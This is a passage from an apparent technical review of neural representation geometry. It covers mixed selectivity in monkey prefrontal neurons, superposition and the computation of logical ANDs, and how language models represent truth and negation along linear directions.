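A model that computes the XOR and stores it along X has the same expression. No probe can distinguish the two cases, because they produce the same set of points. Telling them apart requires tracing how the network produces the X component, or removing that component and seeing what changes in the output.

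### Reading everything and generalising

Neuroscientists had found the same geometry in recordings from monkeys. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, have mixed selectivity, which means they respond to mixtures of features. For example, a neuron may respond to a certain object, but more strongly in one task than in another. A neuron whose response is a sum of separate responses to each feature leaves the points on the flat square. A nonlinear mixture can lift the points off the plane of the square, as the product ab does.

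In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues examined 237 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. After resampling enlarged the set of neurons, a linear classifier could divide the 24 combinations of objects and task into two groups in every possible way, about 16.8 million in total. The recorded neurons' responses spanned 24 dimensions, while those of simulated neurons that each responded to one feature spanned fewer than 8. When the monkeys made mistakes, the nonlinear part of the responses shrank, so they spanned fewer dimensions, but the objects could still be identified from them.

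High dimensionality has the drawback that Marks described for probes. If every combination of features has its own unrelated activation, a classifier can learn any rule, but what it learns from some combinations doesn't carry over to the rest. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) measures both the range of rules that can be learned and how well they generalise. The first measure, shattering dimensionality, is the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. The second, cross-condition generalisation, is the accuracy of a classifier on conditions that were missing from its training data. When the conditions form a flat square, classifiers for both features generalise, but no linear classifier can read XOR. Moving the corners some way out of the plane, as in the example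 above with s = 0.5, makes XOR readable while keeping generalisation good.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four images and had to release or hold a button. The correct responses reversed without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules, or context, was in force. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Just before an image appeared, most of these divisions were readable in all three areas but few generalised, so the points for the eight conditions formed neither a perfect cube nor a random scatter. The divisions that generalised included the context and whether the previous trial had brought a reward.

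A variable can also be readable without generalising at all. After the image appeared, a classifier could read the context from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on new conditions was at chance. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, generalisation for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. Average decoding accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points, but this estimate was much more uncertain and the change was not significant. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results, but the data don't establish that only generalisation was worse on those trials.

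They found the same pattern in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. A probe could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups from the network's second hidden layer, including "even XOR greater than 4", which the network was never trained to output. Only parity and size, the two features it was trained to output, generalised significantly to held-out digits, and only this test distinguished them from the XOR.

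Learning can change which functions are readable. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed two monkeys from their first session on a task where reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. Each trial showed a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond, and only blue with square or green with diamond was rewarded. At first, colour, shape and their XOR could all be read from the prefrontal neurons, as could the width of the shape, which did not affect the reward. Over about five weeks, colour, shape and width became harder to read, while the XOR stayed as readable as before. A classifier trained to read the XOR on trials with one colour also began to work on trials with the other.

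The XOR coincided with expected reward in this task, so the neurons might have been representing only the reward. Wójcik and colleagues therefore added a second pair of colours with the same rule and looked at the activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet predict the reward. The neurons gradually came to respond to each new colour as they did to the old colour with the same meaning, which expected reward can't explain. Unlike Rigotti and colleagues, they found that dimensionality fell as the monkeys learned. They suggest that training may explain the difference, because their monkeys faced a single, complete task from the start, while many other studies build tasks up from parts or switch between tasks.

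## How can many logical operations share one space?

A space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions, so giving every feature and every product of features its own soon uses them up. Superposition gets around this limit by letting the directions overlap slightly, which makes room for an enormous number of nearly orthogonal ones.

### How many directions fit

Suppose we fill m vectors at random with entries of 1/√d and −1/√d. Each has length 1, and the inner product of two of them, their overlap, is typically about 1/√d in size. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses a standard inequality, by which the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most

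2e^(−dμ²/2)

There are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair's overlap exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). With d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3's residual stream, and μ = 0.1, this bound stays below 1% for up to about 2 trillion vectors. The number depends heavily on the permitted overlap. At μ = 0.05, the bound stays below 1% for only 216 vectors, fewer than the 12,288 orthogonal vectors that fit in the same space.

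Overlap causes interference. If an activation is the sum of the directions a_j of the features present, each multiplied by its amount z_j, then a probe along feature i's own direction gives

a_i · activation = z_i + Σ z_j (a_i · a_j)

where the sum runs over the other features. Absent features have an amount of zero and add nothing, so sparsity keeps the error low. With 50 features present in amounts of 1, the random overlaps partly cancel and the interference is typically √(50/12,288), or about 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 then easily tells a present feature from an absent one. With 5,000 present, the interference would be about 0.64, and the reading would be close to useless.

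### Storing a feature and reading it

A network stores a feature if some procedure, however complicated, can recover it from the activation. Reading the feature linearly is stricter, because one fixed probe has to work for all inputs. The table compares these two requirements when k of m features are present. The example has a million features, 50 of them present. For the linear probes, it allows errors below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure.

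| Demand | Dimensions needed grow like | Example | Features that fit in d dimensions grow like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonlinear procedure can recover the features | k log(m/k) | 990 | k e^(cd/k) |
| Linear probes work for a typical input | k log m | 7,600 | e^(cd/k) |
| Linear probes work for every input | k² log m | 645,000 | e^(cd/k²) |

The constant c differs from row to row. The nonlinear procedure looks for the smallest total amount of features that would produce the activation. The two figures for linear probes are guaranteed to be sufficient, so the true requirements may be lower.

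The k² appears because some inputs contain k features that all interfere in the same direction. Their overlaps then add up to kμ, so μ has to shrink like 1/k, and d grows like 1/μ². *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no choice of directions and probes can reduce d by more than a factor of about log k. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't help.

The bound for typical inputs comes from *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), which assumes that feature directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Trained networks may well violate this assumption. Vompa's example is that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions. This helps a probe when they occur together, but the probe must also be able to read unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

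The AND of two stored features can still be read by comparing the sum of their probes with a threshold such as 1.5. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed to read every pair correctly at once, for random directions and inputs. When m = k⁴, reading the individual features takes about 18k ln k dimensions, while reading all the ANDs takes 72k ln k. A slightly higher threshold reduces the latter to 50k ln k, because far more features are absent than present and the largest accidental readings come from absent ones.

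Errors also come in bursts, because an unusually large reading for one feature affects every pair that includes it. In one simulation with a deliberately huge number of features, all 4,096 sampled cases had no errors, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The average error count can therefore be a poor guide to how often such a system fails.

### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

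In that scheme, each AND still needs its own readout unit. A layer could compute the ANDs by giving each pair of inputs a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 inputs, this would take 499,500 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that needs far fewer because each neuron helps compute the AND of many pairs.

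Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each, and has a bias of −1. If n of its inputs are on, it outputs ReLU(n − 1), which is zero unless at least two are on. A single neuron's output doesn't show which ones are on, so to read off "A AND B", we average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given input with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then contain any given pair. If only A, B, C and D are on, the readouts are on average:

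| Pair | Correct answer | Average readout | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both on) | 1 | 1.10 | C or D is in the same subset |
| A and E (one on) | 0 | 0.15 | B, C or D is in the same subset |
| E and F (both off) | 0 | 0.01 | at least two of A, B, C and D are in the same subset |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the first row from the others. Individual readouts vary around these averages, and with only 25 neurons per pair, a few can fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

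Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√d for a layer of d neurons. As d grows, unwanted coincidences become rarer, but each pair still shares about log⁴m neurons. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed tolerance ε, the layer needs only about log⁸m/ε² neurons. This is tiny compared with the roughly m²/2 pairs when m is very large, but not at realistic sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives log⁸m as about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using logarithms to base 2. That would be about 20 times smaller than the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, before counting the constants that the formula omits.

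Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable. To read an AND, one adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. A probe can therefore find an AND that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain the XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B, though the shuffled copy of that model is evidence against this explanation too.

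### Why separability is not enough

A network with several layers has to compute with the results of earlier computations, and this depends on how cleanly a feature is represented. Hänni and colleagues contrast linear separability with a stricter condition. The activations represent a feature f with error ε if some probe r satisfies

|r · activation(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x, where f(x) is 1 or 0. Separability lets the scores come as close to the boundary as they like, while a small error keeps them near 0 or 1.

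Suppose an activation can be any point (x, y) in a square from −1 to 1, with one feature true when x is positive and the other when y is positive. Both features are separable, but no layer can give an output near 1 whenever their AND is true and near 0 whenever it is false. This is because the AND is true at (0.001, 1) and false at (−0.001, 1), and such pairs can be arbitrarily close together, while a layer with fixed weights can increase the distance between two points only by a limited factor.

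Hänni and colleagues say that in this example no layer can make the AND even separable, but that is too strong. Three ReLUs are enough to compute the smaller of the two coordinates:

min(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y)

This is positive exactly when both coordinates are positive. But it can be positive by only 0.001, so slight interference from another feature can reverse the answer.

Small errors are safer, but they grow. If two readings are each within ε of the truth, ReLU(reading₁ + reading₂ − 1) is within 2ε of their AND. An error of 0.01 that doubles at every layer reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to tell true from false. A network can prevent this by rounding along the way. For example,

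ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 3/2)

sends everything below ¼ to 0 and everything above ¾ to 1. Rounding can't rescue a feature that is merely separable, because scores near the boundary stay in between.

A layer in superposition has too few neurons to give each feature two ReLUs for rounding, so features have to share neurons for this step too. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer of d neurons that reduces the interference among up to roughly d^1.5 features, provided the interference is already around 1/√d. By alternating these layers with ones that compute ANDs, they get a deep network that can carry out long chains of logic on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for these deep networks is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

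### A limit on computation

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs by counting the functions it might have to compute. If a network only has to rearrange 1,000 features into a given order, there are 1000! possible orders, or about 2⁸⁵³⁰. Each order needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 1,067 parameters, which require a square matrix for 33 neurons. In general, m′ outputs require on the order of m′ log m′ bits. Since n neurons have about n² connections between layers, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). The same bound holds for computing any chosen list of m′ ANDs, even if the network may make some mistakes.

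A network can store far more features than it can compute. With n neurons, it can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is roughly 11 million for 12,288 neurons, ignoring constant factors. A space with 12,288 dimensions has room for trillions of nearly orthogonal directions, each of which could store a feature.

| Result | Kind | Task | Neurons, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | construction | all pairwise ANDs of m separate inputs | a power of log m |
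| Hänni and colleagues | construction | all pairwise ANDs of m inputs in superposition | √m, times powers of log m |
| Hänni and colleagues | construction | many layers of logic on m features, at most s active | m^(2/3) s², times powers of log m |
| Adler and Shavit | construction | any list of m′ ANDs, without error, few inputs active | √m′ log m′ |
| Adler and Shavit | lower bound | any list of m′ ANDs | √(m′ log m′) |

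The top row is consistent with the lower bound, even though all pairwise ANDs amount to about m²/2 outputs. Computing every AND is a single fixed task, whereas Adler and Shavit's bound applies to a network that can be adapted to any list of ANDs by changing its parameters. Hänni and colleagues also use separate probes to pick out the outputs, and the probes' weights don't count towards the size of the layer. Adler and Shavit's construction picks out the outputs within the network, by routing the inputs of each AND to a group of neurons assigned to that output. These groups overlap.

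### What trained networks do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a small test case in which a network with 50 neurons had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

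Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The inputs entered through nearly orthogonal random directions, and a connection that bypassed the neurons carried their overlaps to the output. This was equivalent to training the neurons on

ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes each target with small amounts of the other inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. They could not fully explain how the original network worked, but its low error is no longer evidence that it computed 100 ReLUs.

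Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training measures errors. The usual loss squares them, so errors of 1 and 0 on two inputs give a total of 1, and errors of 0.7 on both give almost the same total, 0.98. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.48, which strongly favours spreading the error out. The network trained with squares handled half the inputs and ignored the rest, while the one trained with fourth powers handled all 100 about equally well, with a loss 28 times lower than that of the network that handles only half.

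This network assigned each input a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto the neurons of another input's codeword, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network shares its neurons in this way. The pattern resembles the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' work, but the task involves continuous values and a single layer, so it doesn't test Hänni and colleagues' claims about chains of logic.

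The network that Newgas trained on the AND task itself did not form such codewords. Every neuron contributed to every AND, even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. By Newgas's approximate calculation, the variance of the readout error with s active inputs is about s²/d for this dense circuit and s/(√d log²m) for the sparse construction. The dense circuit averages over many more neurons, so its error is lower when s is small and d is large. This comparison is of little use for understanding the network Newgas trained, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, Hänni and colleagues' formula would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, so their construction would not be sparse either. Sharing also stopped working well when about ten or more inputs were on, and training then often produced a network that roughly added the two inputs instead of computing their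 AND.

The evidence for language models is indirect. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence a 2023 experiment on GPT-2 small, in which changing an activation barely affected the output until the change passed a certain size. Rounding would have this effect, but so might other kinds of insensitivity to small changes. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer experiments in which large language models appeared to correct errors in specific features.

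## How do language models represent truth and negation?

Because "not" reverses whether a statement is true, a sentence's truth is the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether the claim without "not" is true. The sentence is true when exactly one of these holds. "Paris is not in Australia" is true because it contains "not" and the claim without it is false, while "Paris is in France" is true because it makes a true claim and has no "not". A model that represents truth in the same way for both kinds of sentence must therefore have computed an XOR.

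### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find the relevant activations, they asked the 13B model whether this statement was true and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same statement about Toronto, which is true. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations at that full stop also form separate clusters for true and false statements. Probes trained to distinguish true from false statements on one topic also worked on very different topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

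A truth probe might only detect how probable a text is. Negated statements help to separate truth from probability, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words but −0.89 for their negations. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, so the truth probes must use something else as well.

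They also tested whether the model uses the direction by adding it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and subtracting it from those for true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities scored 0.77, and subtracting it scored 0.90. A direction derived from the same city statements by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.13 and 0.19. However, a direction derived from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish statements, so part of the effect may come from probability.

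### Why "not" reverses a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues reported in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that the probes failed even when the training data included negated statements. Marks and Tegmark found a more orderly pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that.

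Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation at the full stop as

activation = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements and points the other way for negated ones.

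| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column depends only on whether the city and the country belong together. Bürger and colleagues call t_P the polarity-sensitive truth direction, but it represents whether the claim is true once any "not" is removed. This fits Marks and Tegmark's guess that early layers represent something like "close association" between the words.

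After we subtract μ, affirmative statements lie at τ(t_G + t_P) and negated ones at τ(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements, by taking the difference between the averages, points along t_G + t_P. Its score on a negated statement is

τ(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The scores carry no information if the two directions are equally long, and they reverse if t_P is longer. The same is true of any probe whose training data keep one part of an XOR constant. The angle between the directions doesn't matter because the cross terms cancel. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because t_P then cancels out of the averages.

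In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues used layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. They estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on a sixth. Classifying along t_G was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, whereas classifying along t_P was nearly 0% accurate for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated statements at all, as the formula predicts when the two directions are about equally long.

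*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that a truth direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B reversed on negated ones. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, which means that the polarity-sensitive direction t_P is longer than the general truth direction t_G. If t_P and t_G are orthogonal, t_P is about 1.6 times as long. The AUROC of t_G on negated statements was still 0.954, so a model can represent truth in a usable form even when a stronger signal causes a probe to fail.

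### From association to truth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks:

| Task | What the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | one fact and "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
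| F2 | two facts and "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: (six cities) |
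| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes for F0 were nearly perfect from layer 4 on. On F1, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. They transferred well to F1 from the middle layers on.

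The balance between t_P and t_G changes over the same layers. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had chosen, both explain about 0.33. After that, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share shrinks. If the two directions are orthogonal and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.58 at layer 7, zero at layer 12, and positive later. Marks and Tegmark saw the directions change in the same order, from opposite to orthogonal to aligned.

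Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane of t_G and t_P is a transitional stage rather than a universal property of truth directions. They also say that early probes mainly capture polarity, but polarity alone can't distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia", because both are affirmative. Early probes are better described as detecting whether the city and country match, before the model has combined this with "not".

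The change across layers also bears on an earlier dispute about whether the probes or the models are at fault when probes fail on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The paper concluded that only more capable models represent truth consistently. But it tested each model at a single layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where t_P and t_G balance, so some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later.

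Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced how a model combines "not" with the word it applies to, using prompts of the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They tested whether the model raises the logits of all animals and then suppresses amphibians, or builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours words such as "mammal". By switching off attention layers and examining their outputs in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found both mechanisms, with the second more prominent. Attention first carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian", and middle layers then pass a combined representation to the end of the prompt. For over 80% of the prompts, the middle-layer outputs favoured words related to the negated phrase.

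A model can combine "not" with a concept correctly in its middle layers and still produce the wrong word. Six models ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one for 92 to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of negated ones. Adding "not" shifted the logits in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which makes words associated with the negated concept more likely. When they restricted attention in these layers to the first and current tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the starting layer that gave the best result on the same prompts, so this gain may be somewhat overestimated.

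### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics: logistic regression, a difference between averages, a support vector machine (which uses the boundary with the widest margin) and a small neural network. They tested the probes on combinations such as "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four scored above an AUROC of 0.5 on every topic, for both "and" and "or". Scores were notably higher for "and" than for "or" on three topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words). They suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

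An AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for "and" and "or" statements, because a probe can beat it by checking only half of each statement. In these datasets, each half of an "and" statement is true about 71% of the time, so the whole statement is true half the time. A probe that detected only whether the second half was true would classify every true statement correctly, along with 59% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 79% and an AUROC of 0.79. The corresponding accuracy is 75% for most of the "or" statements, which name two alternatives, at most one of them correct. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained on simple statements, averaged 75.1% on "and" and "or" statements combined, which is no better than checking half of each statement. Part of the shortfall may come from a misplaced classification threshold rather than from the truth direction.

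Poulis and colleagues report stronger evidence. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged an AUROC of 0.96 across F0, F1 and F2. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the probe must have scored at least 0.88 on the "and" statements of F2, which is more than it could have scored from the second half of each statement alone.

Bürger and colleagues asked whether "and" and "or" need directions of their own. They averaged the activations for true and for false statements on each topic and counted the dimensions along which these averages mainly vary. Two were enough for affirmative and negated statements, and adding statements with "and" and "or" didn't produce a significant third. But after they removed t_G and t_P from the training activations, a probe trained partly on "and" statements could still classify new "and" and "or" statements. The model therefore has some further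 structure for these combinations, although it accounts for little of the variance.

### Counting and arithmetic

Truth directions appear later and transfer less well when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic, F4 and F5 needed later layers. The model can solve F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. Most of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three, and performance fell little further with four or five.

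Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes trained on one operation (A1) did well on new A1 examples, much worse on A2 and worse still on A3. Probes trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in activations for F0 and 29% for F2, but only about 1% for F4, F5 and all three arithmetic tasks.

These failures have at least two possible explanations. The model may not compute the answer, or it may compute the answer and represent its truth in a way that a linear probe on the final token misses. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results can't distinguish the two. The harder statements are also longer, which may itself weaken the signal, since Bürger and colleagues found that the squared component along t_G shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens.

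### Instructions and premises

Asking a model to judge a statement changes the direction along which it represents truth. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For F0 to F2, probes trained on the two versions were almost orthogonal, while differently worded questions produced similar directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when the question was included, probes trained on A1 transferred perfectly to F0 to F2, and those trained on A2, which had transferred poorly without it, reached 0.96.

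When the prompt kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were close to those for plain statements, so the question alone didn't produce the effect. Another prompt put an unrelated opening, "Green table running bright.", before the statement and "Answer:". This also changed the directions, though less than a question did, and it didn't improve transfer. The instruction thus seems to matter most when the model is about to answer.

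What comes before a statement can also change how true it appears to a probe. Schouten and colleagues gave Llama2-7b a premise, such as that December is during the winter in New York, and then an answer to a question about when New York has the least daylight. They tested several probes. For a logistic regression probe at layer 18, trained on examples with premises, the average probability that the answer was correct was:

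| Premise | Answer that follows from it | Answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| stated as correct | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| stated as incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Even when the prompt called the premise incorrect, the probabilities moved slightly in the direction the premise supports. The model may have only partly processed "incorrect", or it may have relied on what it learned in training, since the premises are true. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the probes more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise.

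Less reasonably, irrelevant premises also had an effect. For the probe in the table, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters moved the probability a little over half as much as the relevant premise did. For probes trained without premises, the irrelevant text often had as large an effect as the relevant premise. When Schouten and colleagues moved Llama2-13b's representation of an affirmed premise towards "false", the probability of answers that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. Later statements therefore depend partly on where earlier ones lie along this direction.

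*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models can represent information as factual at the start of a long conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Generic facts unrelated to the conversation mostly kept their status. A truth probe may therefore detect what is true in the current context rather than what is true in the world.

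### Negation as a linear map

Earlier work looked for negation as an operation on vectors. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained two connected networks on a game without any human language. The first network received a scene with some objects marked and summarised it in a message of 64 numbers. The second used the message to identify the marked objects. Andreas and Klein matched messages with human descriptions that picked out the same objects, found pairs of messages with opposite meanings, and fitted a single matrix N that turned one message in each pair into the other.

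When Andreas and Klein applied N to new messages, the second network's decisions agreed with the logical negation for 97% of objects. They agreed for every object in 81% of scenes, and for every object in all test scenes for 45% of messages. For "and" and "or", Andreas and Klein applied a matrix to each of two messages and added the results. This matched the correct meaning across all scenes for only 37% of messages for "and" and 19% for "or". Agreement on individual objects for "and" was 90%, but a simple rule that accepted only exact copies of the original targets reached 81%.

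They described the effect of N as roughly a reflection through a central point. Bürger and colleagues' equation implies something similar for language models. Inserting "not" reverses the signs of both τ and p, so τp stays the same:

τ t_G + τp t_P → −τ t_G + τp t_P

Negation changes the average μ, reverses the component along t_G, and leaves the component along t_P unchanged. A linear map can reverse the t_G component by multiplying only that component by −1, but a fixed steering vector can't do this for all statements because true and false ones have to move in opposite directions.

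Adding or removing the word "not" is easier for a steering vector. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) derived one direction per model from English sentences and applied it in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. In three models, the direction added negation in at least 85.6% of cases and removed it in at least 88.0%. The direction controls whether a sentence is negated, which is a different feature from whether the sentence is true.

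### A direction, a plane or a computation?

A single direction represents the truth of simple statements well in later layers. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated t_G at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B and found that it separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements. A single direction works less well when the statements vary more. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of two more difficult datasets, the scores were 0.638 and 0.841. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that the domain-specific ones are more effective for steering.

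The plane explains why probes fail on negated statements, but any single topic would fit a plane automatically. The equation gives each topic only two truth-related vectors, t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and any two vectors lie in a plane. The substantive claim is that different topics share the same plane. The two main dimensions explained just over 60% of the variance in the averages that Bürger and colleagues computed, and true and false statements about cities remained separable after the researchers removed both directions. Comparisons of numbers needed only t_G.

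The layer-by-layer account fits the evidence best. It explains why the same probe reverses at layer 7 and transfers at layer 16, which the plane can describe but not predict. It also allows for a single direction once the model has combined the fact with "not". Its weakness is that the evidence about t_P and t_G comes from decoding, while the interventions by Zhou and colleagues used a different kind of prompt. None of these studies removed t_P in an early layer to see whether t_G still appeared later. If it did, the model would have to be computing the truth of negated statements in some other way.

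## How are categories and their hierarchies represented?

The category "dog" lies inside the category "mammal", and a geometric account has to explain why every dog is a mammal but not every mammal is a dog. A direction between opposites, such as male and female, doesn't work for "mammal", which has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the earlier theory to features that a word either has or lacks, such as "is an animal", in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

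### Polytopes and right angles

Park and colleagues again work with the last layer of a language model and with whitened word vectors, which give the causal inner product. Write g(y) for the vector of the word y and a for the vector that represents "animal". Adding a to the final activation should make animal words more probable, but it shouldn't favour some animals over others. It changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

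a · (g(dog) − g(cat))

so this has to be zero. Every animal word must then have the same inner product with a. All other words must share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. On this idealised account, a cat is exactly as much of an animal as a dog, though Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy it only approximately. The shared value also gives a a definite length, which a mere direction doesn't have.

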